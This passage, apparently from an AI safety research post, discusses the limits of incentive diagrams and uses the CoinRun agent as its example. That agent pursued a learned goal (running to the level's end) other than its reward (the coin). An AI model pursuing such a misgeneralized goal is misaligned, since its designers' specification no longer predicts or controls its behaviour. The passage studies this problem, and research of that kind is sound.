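The hardest problem is that a trained policy may be far from optimal, or may pursue something other than its reward. The world-model theorems tolerate some regret, but the incentive theorems don't. The CoinRun agent did well in training, where running to the end of the level also took it to the coin, but when the coin was moved, it still ran to the end. A diagram with the coin as its utility describes what training rewarded but predicts the wrong behaviour once the coin moves. Replacing the utility with the learned goal would fix this, but researchers would first have to identify that goal, and they have tried the existing measures of goal-directedness mostly on small problems.
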